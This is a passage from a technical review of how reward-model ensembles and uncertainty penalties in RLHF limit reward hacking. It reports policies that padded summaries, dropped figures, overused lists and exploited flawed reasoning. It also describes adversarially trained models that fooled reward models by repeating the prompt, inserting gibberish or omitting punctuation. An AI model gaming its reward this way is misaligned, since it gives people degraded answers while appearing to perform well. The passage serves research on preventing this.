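With the smallest reward models, every method overoptimised, though the pretraining ensemble lost the least. With 770 million parameters, only the single reward model overoptimised. The largest single reward model also began to fail when the penalty coefficient dropped to 0.01, while the pretraining ensemble's score rose to 2.65. With a strong penalty of 0.3, all three methods scored about 0.76 at the largest size. The ensembles therefore made a difference only once the policy had moved far from the reference policy.

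The advantage of separate pretraining was less consistent on Reddit posts. With the largest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.36 and 2.37 under the mean rule, compared with 1.73 for a single model. Under the median rule, the pretraining ensemble scored 2.43 and the other ensemble scored 2.21.

Subtracting the standard deviation again gave mixed results. With the smallest reward models on dialogue and a KL coefficient of 0.025, it raised the fine-tuning ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64.

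All these scores are probably too favourable. With PaLM 2 as the judge, policies that moved further from the reference policy won less often, and the decline was clearer than in the T5 judge's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can overestimate how well a policy performs. The ensembles still scored better under PaLM 2, and the pretraining ensembles did especially well on dialogue.

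### Reward hacks that the ensembles did not stop

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the trained policies' responses. They identified five habits that distinguished these responses from both the reference policy's outputs and the human data, then measured how each habit developed during training. For this they used pretraining ensembles, the more diverse kind, made up of 770-million-parameter reward models whose scores were combined with the mean rule.

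In the dialogue task, the policy learned to answer with lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data contained a list, compared with roughly half of the policy's responses by the end of training. The same happened with policies trained on three of the five ensemble members individually.

Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post doubled too. Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but even the summaries they preferred were much shorter than the policy's. In the news task, the policy's summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, because a vague statement is less likely to contradict the article. The two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally on that task, and neither was much better than a single reward model, probably because every reward model rewarded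 the same simple strategy.

These measurements show a large change in style, but they don't directly show that quality fell, since some people may like lists. The evidence of lower quality is stronger for the summaries, because a summary is less useful when it approaches the length of the post or leaves out the figures from a news report. Human ratings would have shown how much quality the policies lost.

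In simulated experiments, Dai and colleagues recorded response length for ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Under the variance-penalty rule, responses grew almost to the maximum length the policy could produce, as they did in ordinary PPO. Under the worst-case rule, they stayed shorter. A harsher rule can therefore limit length somewhat, though Dai and colleagues attributed this to the rule being conservative in general, not to its identifying the long responses as bad.

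### Why the members agreed

One cause is the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in these datasets, so training on them pushes any reward model towards rewarding length. The paper argues that correcting for length alone can shift optimisation pressure to another bias, such as agreement with the user's opinions.

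Gaps in the data can have the same effect as biases. An early policy from Bai's team recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. The team had collected data on harmful requests by asking crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two replies. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but little about how to reply well to a sensitive message, and training it with another random seed would not have filled that gap.

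A second cause is the way reward models extrapolate. Suppose five members add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters. For a summary with 1,000 extra characters, the average bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is 1.4. The members disagree more about this summary than about a short one, but the bonus grows just as fast as the disagreement. Subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 8.6 points, and the worst-case rule leaves 8. Under the variance-penalty rule with λ = 0.5, further length would start to lower the score only after 5,000 extra characters.

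Disagreement can even shrink if researchers measure it in predicted probabilities, as Gleave and Irving did. If three ensemble members score one response −1, 0 and 1 points above another, their predicted probabilities that it will be preferred are 27%, 50% and 73%. If the leads are 5, 6 and 7 points, the spread in scores is the same, but all three probabilities are above 99%. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where either response might be preferred, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation pushes responses away from that data. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore distance from the training data, including Monte Carlo dropout.

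Afrin and Shihab make the difference between disagreement and error precise. They split each member's error into a part c that all K members share and an independent part u of its own. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (K − 1)/K

When ensemble members share errors, they can disagree less, and so look more certain, than the members of a much more accurate ensemble. For five members with a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, the expected disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of the mean's error is 1.02. For five members with no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8, ten times as much, but the variance of the mean's error is only 0.2.

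They also prove that scores alone are not enough to determine the error that all ensemble members share. The scores would be the same if some responses were truly better and every member's error on them were lower by the same amount. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as human ratings or answers known to be correct.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives a related result for policies trained on an ensemble's mean, treating each member as an independent draw from some training process. As the number of members n grows, the optimal policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble's mean tends to lie closer to the biased average.

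This also explains the ranking in Eisenstein's experiments. If ensemble members differ only in their fine-tuning seed, their average keeps the peculiarities of their shared pretraining run. Using a different pretraining run for each member averages out those peculiarities too. Neither method removes a preference for length that comes from the labellers.

The theorem establishes what a very large ensemble converges to, but gives little guidance about an ensemble of five. Its bound contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the KL coefficient. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 5 × 10¹⁸. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments.

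### Why the two 2023 studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles, combined with a small KL penalty in PPO, prevent overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues later concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Neither pretraining ensembles nor the amount of best-of-n selection can explain the Eisenstein team's more negative conclusion. Pretraining ensembles did better than the fine-tuning ensembles that Coste's team used, and Coste's study used far more best-of-n selection.

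The most likely explanation is the source of the labels. If people favour long answers more than they should, a gold reward model trained on their choices shares the bias, so a simulated experiment cannot detect overoptimisation that exploits it. Coste's team added random errors to the labels, but these favour no particular kind of response. In Eisenstein's experiments, the reward models learned the labellers' habits along with their other preferences, and the judge, PaLM 2, did not learn from those labels.

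The compared responses also came from different sources. In Coste's experiment, the policy's own starting model generated them. In the dialogue task, a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model generated them, but the policy was a small version of PaLM 2, so the reward models scored unfamiliar text from the first step of policy training.

Training length may have contributed. Coste's main runs lasted 3,000 PPO steps, while Eisenstein's team trained for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, at each strength of the KL penalty. They note that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its KL divergence. However, Coste's ensembles remained stable in the runs that continued to 10,000 steps.

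The studies also used different standards for success. Coste and colleagues counted an ensemble as successful if the gold score did not fall. By that standard, the pretraining ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues also succeeded with the two larger reward model sizes, according to the T5 judge. Their more negative verdict is based on failures with the smallest reward models, the second judge's results, and behaviors that an average score does not reveal.

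### Diversity in current models

Most developers cannot afford to pretrain a language model five times, but they can build reward models on open models from different companies. Recent work gives some idea of how much diversity this adds.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". When one developer trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same comparisons, the Gemma version ranked "Love" first and the Llama version ranked "Freedom"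 first.

To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through. They became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

Mixing model families produces lasting differences between ensemble members and is much cheaper than repeated pretraining. But Christian and colleagues measured these differences in one-word answers about values on which reasonable people differ, so their experiments don't show whether a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model would disagree about a padded summary. Training on extra comparisons also makes the members more alike, which removes accidents of pretraining but may leave less disagreement to flag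 mistakes in the comparisons themselves.

Ensemble members give different scores even when they share a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached nine extra scoring heads to a partly trained reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, then continued training on the same data. The variance of the heads' scores ranged from 3 to 14. Unless the heads share a zero point, part of that variance comes from arbitrary constants and is unrelated to which response is better.

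Other measurements suggest that different models share much of their error. Afrin and Shihab estimated that an ensemble of four evaluators, drawn from a pool of five models in three families, was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The real number could be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, which adds its own noise.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested diversity in groups of language models that answer questions by majority vote. Across ten benchmarks, groups chosen for diversity in the processes that seem to have produced their models gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The improvement is modest, and the experiment included nothing optimised to mislead the models.

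*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against a mixed group of evaluators, although these were language models answering a yes-or-no question instead of reward models trained on human preferences. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Three were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the policy itself.

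The combined reward was smoother than the policy's own evaluation, but accuracy still improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as the policy found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving the evaluators correct answers worked far better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable with answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers for 1%.

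## Training runs with cheaper uncertainty estimates

Full ensembles need more compute to score each response during policy training, and they take up memory that could hold one larger reward model. Several groups have looked for uncertainty estimates that need only one network, and for ways to use them other than lowering the score of each uncertain response.

### AdvPO and the worst plausible reward head

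In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) estimated uncertainty from the last layer, or head, of an ordinary reward model. The model's score is φ · e, where e is the embedding of the prompt and response and φ is the list of weights in the head. They argue that the embedding generalises well because it comes from pretraining on a huge amount of text, while the head depends entirely on a limited set of comparisons. Their method, AdvPO, therefore treats only the head as uncertain.

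The uncertainty of a response is

u = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + sum over all compared responses of e eᵀ

This resembles the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*. M has to be inverted only once. After that, the formula takes about 17 million multiplications for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, which is negligible compared with running a 7-billion-parameter model.

However, M adds up the embeddings of individual responses, while the matrix in *RewardUQ* adds up differences between the two responses in each comparison. Suppose there are 100 comparisons between responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), as in Zhu's example, and that λ and b are both 1. The comparisons contain no information about the first feature. The matrix of differences gives a response with features (1, 0) an uncertainty of 1, the same as with no data. AdvPO's matrix gives it about 0.1, so AdvPO can assign low uncertainty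 to a direction even when the comparisons contain no information about it.

The next step is to define a confidence region around the trained head φ̂. It contains every φ for which

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

Like Zhu's uncertainty set, the region is narrow in directions that are well covered according to M. AdvPO trains the policy against the least favourable head in this region. It also subtracts the average score of a set of acceptable responses, such as those the labellers preferred, to measure how much the policy improves on them.

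Write g for the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of these acceptable responses. The least favourable head is φ̂ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g), which gives the policy a value of

φ̂ · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

This has the same form as Zhu's pessimistic value. AdvPO turns it into a reward for each response by subtracting b · eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the score. Standard PPO can then maximise this reward, with an optional KL penalty.

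### Why AdvPO subtracts less than a penalty on each response

Suppose the weight on one feature could be wrong by 1 in either direction. The policy's answers to two prompts have values of +1 and −1 on this feature, and the acceptable responses average zero. A penalty on each response lowers both scores by 1. But any error in the weight that overrates one answer underrates the other by the same amount. AdvPO uses the head that most lowers the policy's average, and since no head changes the average here, it subtracts nothing. If both answers had a value of +1, AdvPO would subtract 1 from each, just as the per-response penalty does.

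Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's objective is less conservative than penalising each response separately. It can raise the score of an unfamiliar response if that response brings the policy's average back towards the acceptable responses.

AdvPO protects only against errors in the reward model's head. For an infinitely wide network, the underlying theorem bounds the reward model's error by u plus a constant. AdvPO leaves out the constant, which represents errors in the embedding. Every head in the confidence region shares those errors.

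### What happened when AdvPO trained a policy

In a simulated experiment, a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled comparisons to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with 30% of pairs mislabelled at random. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty. Under ordinary PPO, the gold score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising. Under AdvPO, the gold score stayed high and the policy stayed close to the reference policy. The uncertainty estimate rose as the two scores diverged. The estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the divergence less closely, especially on Reddit summaries, and using five models did not fix this.

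Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on human comparisons of dialogue responses and summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses from the resulting policies twice, once in each order. When its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss percentages on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts.

| Opponent | Dialogue, won | Dialogue, lost | Summaries, won | Summaries, lost |
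|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with acceptable responses subtracted | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| AdvPO without acceptable responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion reward models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77 | 20 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84 | 16 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but much of its lead on summaries came from the acceptable responses. Its lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too. AdvPO also beat its own version without them by 57 points, which suggests that this version was about as good as ordinary PPO. PPO with the same acceptable responses is the best comparison for isolating the effect of pessimism. AdvPO's lead over it on either task alone is small enough to be due to chance, though the two results together are less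 likely to be.

The choice of checkpoints also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, which is the score that PPO learns to exploit. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from a better stopping rule.

The LoRA ensemble in the last row follows *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), which trains several small adapters on one language model and adds a training term that encourages them to differ. It weights the uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty separately. Zhang and colleagues tried this version and one whose adapters differed only in random seeds, and reported the better result for each task. The poor result is evidence against the method, but it comes from a paper proposing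 a competing one. AdvPO has had little independent testing in policy training. *RewardUQ* later tested a similar estimator, but only offline.

### Heads that predict a spread of scores

Another inexpensive design makes a reward model output a mean and a standard deviation instead of one score. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, attached five such heads to one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They call the result a Bayesian reward-model ensemble. During training, each example goes to one randomly chosen head, which draws a score from its predicted distribution and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from a target t. On average, this penalty is

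(mean − t)² + (standard deviation)²

Training therefore pushes the standard deviation towards zero even where human ratings vary widely. Any remaining spread may mean that a head has had little training on similar responses, which would make the spread closer to epistemic than aleatoric uncertainty. However, the loss does not ensure that the spread is calibrated.

The policy's objective combines two rewards:

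λ · (mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation) + (1 − λ) · (lowest reward among the heads)

The second term depends on disagreement between heads and partially applies the worst-case rule. Yan and colleagues varied λ and tested the policies on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. After 800 PPO steps, average accuracy was 2.42% higher with λ = 0.4 and 2.03% higher with λ = 0.6 than with λ = 1, which uses no worst-case term. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99% and 1.40%.

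Training on the lowest reward gave better results than training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the mean of the heads gave results between the two and also tended to make the policy worse late in training. On most datasets where PPO had a clear effect, the mixture with λ = 0.6 beat the mean. Benchmarks with fixed answers can reveal damage to a model's abilities, but they do not measure whether people would find its responses more helpful.

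Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, separated the two kinds of uncertainty more explicitly. Their reward model predicts a normal distribution for each of several rated qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. It is trained by maximum likelihood, so each variance grows to match how far the ratings fall from the prediction. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty by summing these variances. For epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models and took the largest gap between the models' scores. Training with the squared-distance loss produced more accurate rankings of responses but worse measures of uncertainty, so the team used maximum likelihood in their uncertainty experiments.

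Their policy-training runs used the single model, so they tested the aleatoric estimate. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy answered 8,000 prompts and the reward model ranked the answers to create comparisons. Training on all the comparisons made the policy worse. When the researchers discarded the more uncertain half, the policy did better than one trained with another reward model designed to match the first.

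Lou and colleagues also ran PPO with a penalty on responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's responses with the starting model's, judging each pair in both orders. The policy trained without the penalty won 60.2% of the time. Policies trained with the penalty won more often at all three thresholds tested, and most often at the most lenient one. The researchers think stricter thresholds left too few usable responses to learn from.

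*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) learns a mean and a spread from ordinary comparisons, without ratings. It replaces the single-score Bradley-Terry probability with an average over both responses' reward distributions:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ and r₂ are drawn from the two distributions. A two-point lead with no spread gives a probability of 88%. If the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of 2, the probability drops to about 78%. But a lead of about 1.25 points with no spread gives 78% as well. One pair of responses therefore can't show whether the lead is small or the spread is large. The model has to learn this from how similar responses fare against many opponents.

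The method measures uncertainty by how much the reward distributions overlap, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward during PPO. Because the spread of these distributions is fitted to inconsistent preferences, it mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers tested the uncertainty estimates and the method's effect on reward hacking, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model and four public preference datasets. Their baselines included an ordinary ensemble and the Bayesian ensemble from *Reward-Robust RLHF*.

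### Should a policy avoid responses that people disagree about?

Disagreement makes a reward harder to estimate. If ratings of similar responses have a standard deviation of 2, the average of four independent ratings has a standard error of 1. With 400 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.1, and an epistemic penalty would shrink by the same factor of ten. An aleatoric penalty would stay at 2, even though the average rating is now known quite precisely.

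Lou and colleagues defend using either kind of uncertainty because high uncertainty from any source makes the reward model's prediction unreliable. Their results give this some support. The predicted variance was larger for arithmetic problems, their stand-in for unfamiliar prompts, and the reward model was more accurate on held-out comparisons when uncertainty was low. A variance fitted to the model's errors can be high for subjects the model predicts poorly as well as for those on which people disagree. But responses that exploit a reward model may not resemble difficult arithmetic. If every training example with a certain format received consistent ratings, the predicted variance can stay low for an extreme version of that format.

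A developer may have other reasons to avoid contested responses, such as preferring an answer that almost everyone finds acceptable to one that most people love and some find offensive. That is a decision about whose preferences count, which more data wouldn't settle. Applying the penalty to every prompt would also discourage unusual fiction, frank advice and jokes. As a remedy for overoptimisation, the penalty is justified only to the extent that disagreement coincides with reward-model error.

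### Making the KL penalty depend on variance

*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) used uncertainty to control how far the policy can move. Its reward model is the one described earlier, with ten heads on a Gemma backbone and score variances between 3 and 14. Arbitrary constants do not explain all of this variation, because the heads also disagreed about the score difference between preferred and rejected responses.

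The ten heads are less independent than separately trained reward models because they share a backbone, which the researchers partly trained and then froze. With fixed embeddings, the loss for a linear head is convex, so heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons would normally reach nearly the same weights. These heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their disagreement probably reflects their different starting weights.

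Gopalan (2024) explained the rule in a talk, also called *Towards Reliable Alignment*: the language model should not move far in directions where the reward model lacks confidence. The training objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where σ² is the variance of the heads' scores. The papers give the best policy as proportional to π₀ · exp(r / (βσ²)), and compare r/σ² with the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh return against risk. This solution is correct only when all responses to a prompt have the same variance. Setting the derivative to zero while keeping the total probability at 1 gives

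π = π₀ · exp((r − c) / (βσ²) − 1)

with c chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Adding ten points to every score raises c by ten and leaves this policy unchanged, as it should. The published formula would instead shift probability towards low-variance responses. Under the corrected formula, a response with an extremely high variance ends up with about 37% of its reference probability, almost regardless of its score, provided that other responses have moderate variances.

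The papers define risk as the probability that a trained policy is no better than the reference policy. Their main theoretical claim is that limiting the distance between the two policies with a variance-weighted constraint never carries more risk than using an ordinary one. The theorem uses a simpler measure of distance than KL divergence. In an example with three responses, weighting by variance reduces the risk from 39% to 0.15%. The proof assumes that the reward errors are independent, with mean zero and known variances, so it doesn't cover systematic errors shared by every head.

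The first experiment trained GPT-2 to continue short openings of film reviews, with at most ten tokens per response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model scored the responses. The researchers trained 40 policies with each method and adjusted the penalties so that both sets had about the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy scored 0.19 on average, ordinary PPO 0.34 and the variance-aware method 0.22. The variance between runs was 0.06 for PPO and 0.012 for the variance-aware method.

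The new method's results therefore varied less, but it lost most of the improvement. If the scores are roughly normal, it had about a 39% chance of falling below the reference average, compared with 27% for ordinary PPO, because its average score was only just above the reference.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the 2025 follow-up, reports a better result for GPT-2. The experiment used general instruction prompts, responses of up to 32 tokens and 80 policies per method. Mean scores were 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the variance-aware method, a difference that could be due to chance. The variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the measured risk fell from 29% to 5%. The method made results more consistent in both experiments, but its effects on average quality and on the chance of falling below the reference policy differed.

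The follow-up also trained Mistral 7B and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In these runs, larger language models estimated an interval for how attractive a diverse population would find each text's style. The risk fell in all six combinations of policy and scoring model. The largest drop was from 36% to 7%, and the smallest was from 29% to 24%. Average scores did not change significantly.

These runs provide little evidence about reward hacking. The training reward was a random number from the interval, and the "true" reward was the interval's midpoint, so the noise averaged zero and the policy had no systematic error to exploit. The Qwen runs also used a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, more than a thousand times smaller than in the other runs, so the policy can hardly have changed. The intervals represent disagreement about taste, so this is another test of aleatoric uncertainty.

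### Averaging weights and training for pessimism

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) were introduced in 2024 as an alternative to ensembles that uses less compute. Developers fine-tune several reward models from the same starting model with different settings, then average their weights into one network. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used six models, as WARM's developers recommended. Training takes as much compute as training an ensemble, but scoring a response requires running only one model. WARM produces no uncertainty estimate, so it protects against reward errors only by averaging out those that differ between the models.

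*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM where it should be weakest, with reward models that scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones. PPO increased the share of biased responses with WARM and with two other methods designed to resist reward hacking, but much faster with WARM. In best-of-n, both the bias and the win rate rose with the number of samples, almost identically for all three methods. Averaging models that share a preference preserves it, as the results with ordinary ensembles would suggest.

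*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds pessimism into the reward model itself. After ordinary training, the method fine-tunes the reward model to lower the scores of responses that an optimised policy would choose, while still fitting the human comparisons. Policy training then uses one score with no separate uncertainty term. The researchers ran PPO with and without a KL penalty on both the ordinary and the pessimistic reward. Without the penalty, PPO exploited the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained on the pessimistic one did better without the penalty than with it.

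### Asking a stronger judge

Uncertainty estimates can also determine when to consult a second model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model to judge the pairs of responses on which it is confident and send the rest to a large language model that reasons about its verdict. This takes far less compute than having the large language model judge every pair.

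Xu and colleagues compared this rule with choosing pairs at random. Both versions send the same number of pairs to the same stronger judge, so any difference comes from the choice of pairs. Choosing by uncertainty led to significantly higher accuracy on reward-model benchmarks. They also report better policies when they used the system in online RLHF.

Unlike a penalty, this approach does not treat an unfamiliar response as bad. If the response is good, the judge can rate it highly and the policy can keep improving. But the judge cannot correct mistakes the reward model makes confidently, because it only receives the uncertain cases.

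### Comparisons with a well-tuned KL penalty

An uncertainty penalty usually keeps the policy near familiar responses, so a stronger KL penalty might achieve the same result with less effort. To rule this out, researchers would need to run ordinary PPO with many KL coefficients and compare its best result with the best result from the uncertainty penalty.

In AdvPO's simulated experiment, ordinary PPO had no KL penalty. Since AdvPO kept the policy close to the reference policy, a KL penalty might have prevented some of the same decline. The experiments with human comparisons used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and do not show how PPO would have done with a better coefficient.

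A worst-case rule can also act like a stronger KL penalty because it narrows the range of rewards. Yan and colleagues illustrated this by replacing the scores from their five heads with random numbers. After 200 PPO steps, the policy deteriorated less when it was trained on the lowest of five random numbers than when it was trained on a single random number, and least of all when every reward was zero. The lowest number contains no information about quality, but its standard deviation is about two thirds that of a single number. In the RLHF objective, multiplying all rewards by two thirds has the same effect on the best policy as raising the KL coefficient β by half. Zhang and colleagues guarded against a related problem by rescaling AdvPO's rewards after subtracting the penalty.

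Banerjee and Gopalan checked more directly by matching their GPT-2 policies' KL divergence from the reference policy. In the follow-up, this required a coefficient of 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the variance-aware method. With the divergence matched, the variance-aware method gave more consistent results than PPO in both experiments, but its average quality was lower in the first and about the same in the second. This comparison also doesn't show how well PPO would do at the KL divergence that works best for it.

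*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* gives the clearest evidence that a different reward can make the KL penalty unnecessary, but it compares training with and without the penalty rather than tuning the penalty's strength. Coste and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2023. They gave each method the KL coefficient with the best gold score and still found an advantage for conservative ensembles, but they used several full reward models and a simulated judge. An advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty on human preference data remains to be shown for methods that need less compute.

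## Training an adversary to find responses that fool the reward model

Penalising disagreement keeps a policy away from doubtful responses but leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement to find and correct those mistakes. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model (the adversary) to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. They then retrain the first reward model with these responses as examples of bad answers.

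### How the adversary works

Write r₁ for the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ for the score from the second one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each response, the adversary receives

r₁ − λ · r₂ if r₁ > T, and r₁ − 25 otherwise

The threshold T is the average r₁ score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

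The large λ stops the adversary from producing responses that both reward models score highly. Suppose the two models score one response 5 and 2, and another 0.5 and −2. With λ = 1, the adversary's rewards are 3 and 2.5, which favors the first response even though both models score it well above average. With λ = 10, the rewards are −15 and 20.5, which favors the second.

The threshold rules out text that nobody would mistake for a good answer. Without it, a response that both models score −3 would receive 27 points at λ = 10, although it fools neither of them.

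The adversary starts as a copy of the reference policy and trains with the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, which here samples four responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three. Bukharin and colleagues collect the adversary's responses throughout training and keep those that pass two tests. The target's score must exceed T, and r₁ − λ · r₂ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the reference policy's responses. If those values are normally distributed, only about 2.5% of the reference policy's responses would pass the second test.

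Each surviving response then becomes the rejected response in a preference pair. The preferred response comes from the reference policy and is one that the target scores above the reference average. No person labels these pairs. They can strongly influence training because the target scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one, which produces a high loss.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

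### When disagreement tracks quality

Bukharin and colleagues ran a simulated experiment to test how well disagreement between reward models predicts response quality. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models, with different random seeds, on comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on the reference policy's responses and −0.70 on the adversary's. Disagreement therefore accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in gold score in the first set and 49% in the second. The target reward model gave similar scores to both sets.

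The adversary's responses had higher levels of disagreement, and a wider range of disagreement strengthens a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same, but the range would have to be about 20 times as wide to explain the whole increase. The definition of disagreement may explain more of it. The paper uses the same symbol for the standard deviation of the two scores and for r₁ − λ · r₂, so it is unclear which one these correlations use. With λ around 10, the second quantity is mostly r₂ with its sign reversed. The correlation of −0.70 may then show little more than that the second reward model correctly gives the adversary's responses low scores.

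If disagreement is unrelated to quality among ordinary responses, penalising it from the start of training adds noise, because the policy still writes mostly ordinary responses and the penalty lowers the scores of good and bad ones alike. The penalty becomes informative later, if the policy reaches responses on which the models disagree unusually strongly. Bukharin and colleagues therefore think disagreement is better suited to finding adversarial responses than to penalising the policy throughout training. Eisenstein's best-of-n results fit this view, since penalising disagreement improved little on plain averaging. Applying the penalty only when disagreement exceeds a high threshold would avoid much of the noise.

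Despite the correlation of −0.05, an early penalty could still help if, among responses with the same score, those with more disagreement tend to be worse. The correlation can hide this pattern because it pools responses with different scores. If higher-scoring responses tend to be better and also have more disagreement, that trend can cancel out the pattern among responses with the same score.

### How often the attacks succeeded

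In the simulated experiment, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the target scored the response above the reference average and the gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. The adversary wrote four responses to each of 128 prompts, and the researchers kept the one with the most disagreement. The adversary succeeded on 93% of training prompts and all held-out prompts. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, never succeeded.

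An ordinary policy, trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, met the standard on only about 1% of held-out prompts. It mostly wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. In this experiment, the adversary found far more severe failures than ordinary optimisation did, and correcting the severe failures may not correct the milder ones.

The researchers then attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. They used the 70-billion model as the second reward model when attacking the other two, and an in-house NVIDIA model when attacking the 70-billion model. An attack counted as successful if the judge preferred the ordinary response even though the target scored the adversarial one higher. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each response, judged 50 pairs per method. Two language models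 judged responses to 128 prompts and had to prefer the ordinary response regardless of which response came first.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

With human judges, TextFooler and the overtrained policy succeeded between 13% and 24% of the time.

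Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to answers without punctuation.

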